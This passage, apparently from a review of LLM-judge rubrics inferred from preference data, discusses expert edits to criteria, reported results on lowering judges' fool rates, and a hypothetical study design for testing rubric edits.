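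Shi and colleagues did not measure how much time revision saved. Tkachenko and colleagues call the savings from reviewing generated rubrics "enormous" but give no figure. ClinAlign gives a rough idea of the savings for inferred rubrics. Its physicians' work, including correcting the drafts, cost about $2 per question, while each rubric that clinicians wrote for Hyperscribe cost $29.50. The tasks and required checks differed, so the true saving could be much smaller.

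Roy and colleagues ran the closest test of edits to inferred criteria, although a model made the edits, choosing from seven types of repair. One type adds a clause about what not to reward, such as bullet points that contribute nothing. Another caps the score, for example at 2 out of 5 if the answer includes a false claim. The team kept only edits that lowered the fool rate without making judges less consistent on a development set.

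These repairs lowered the average fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges (0.531 to 0.519) and preference accuracy (65.0% to 64.9%) barely changed. These results are encouraging, but the 0.1-point change in accuracy could mean that few verdicts changed or that many changed and canceled out. When the model that confirms exploits was checked against human raters, 6 of the 22 answers it flagged were not exploits.

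### How to test an edit directly

It is hard to find a published study in which people edited an inferred rubric and then checked which individual verdicts changed. Such a study would be fairly simple to run. Take the doctor's edit from "gives a thorough answer" to "gives the information the patient needs and no more." Before running the judge, two doctors read 500 preference pairs and predict which verdicts should flip. The judge then scores every pair with the old rubric, with the old rubric again to measure noise, and with the edited one. The results might look like this:

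| Doctors' prediction | Pairs | Flips on a rerun | Flips after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should flip | 40 | 1 | 30 |
| Should not flip | 460 | 9 | 16 |

The edit flipped 75% of the 40 verdicts it was meant to flip. It also changed 3.5% of the verdicts that should have stayed the same, compared with 2.0% on the rerun, so it caused unintended changes in about 1.5% of those pairs, or 7 pairs. With so few intended flips, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so a real study should include more pairs that should flip.

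Preference accuracy would be a misleading measure of whether the edit worked, because the doctor wants to overrule annotators who liked padding. If all 30 intended flips went against the recorded choices, a successful edit would lower accuracy by 6 points.

The researchers should also test a paraphrase of the original criterion, which ought to cause no more flips than a rerun. They could then infer the rubric again from the same data, keeping the doctor's edit fixed, and count how many of the 30 flips remain.

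### Dividing the work between experts and software

The Google developers' many deletions suggest that experts could often let software draft criteria and then decide which to keep. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) gives a similar reason for this arrangement, arguing that models are limited less by how well they generate criteria than by how well they rank them. Its criteria come from task instructions and source documents, not preferences, but inference from preference pairs also tends to produce a large pool that someone has to choose from.

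If experts could only approve or veto the software's proposed criteria, they couldn't add any that were missing. They should write down the few requirements they consider essential before they see the software's list. This matters most for rare emergencies, which preference data may barely cover. The experts could then review the proposed criteria with examples of answers that each one favors. It may help to keep this review separate from grading, since one *iRULER* participant found it overwhelming to judge a rubric and an essay at the same time.

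Experts could assign each criterion a level of importance, as they did for PRBench, and software could use preference data to fit the exact weight within that level's range. A criterion for warning about chest pain would then keep a high weight even if it determined the preference in only one pair in 200.

For legal exams, *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading, recommends that the examiner write or review the criteria for each task. The judge and rubric must then correctly grade answers with known outcomes before they grade real ones. The same check would suit inferred rubrics, and a developer should repeat it after every edit or change of judge.
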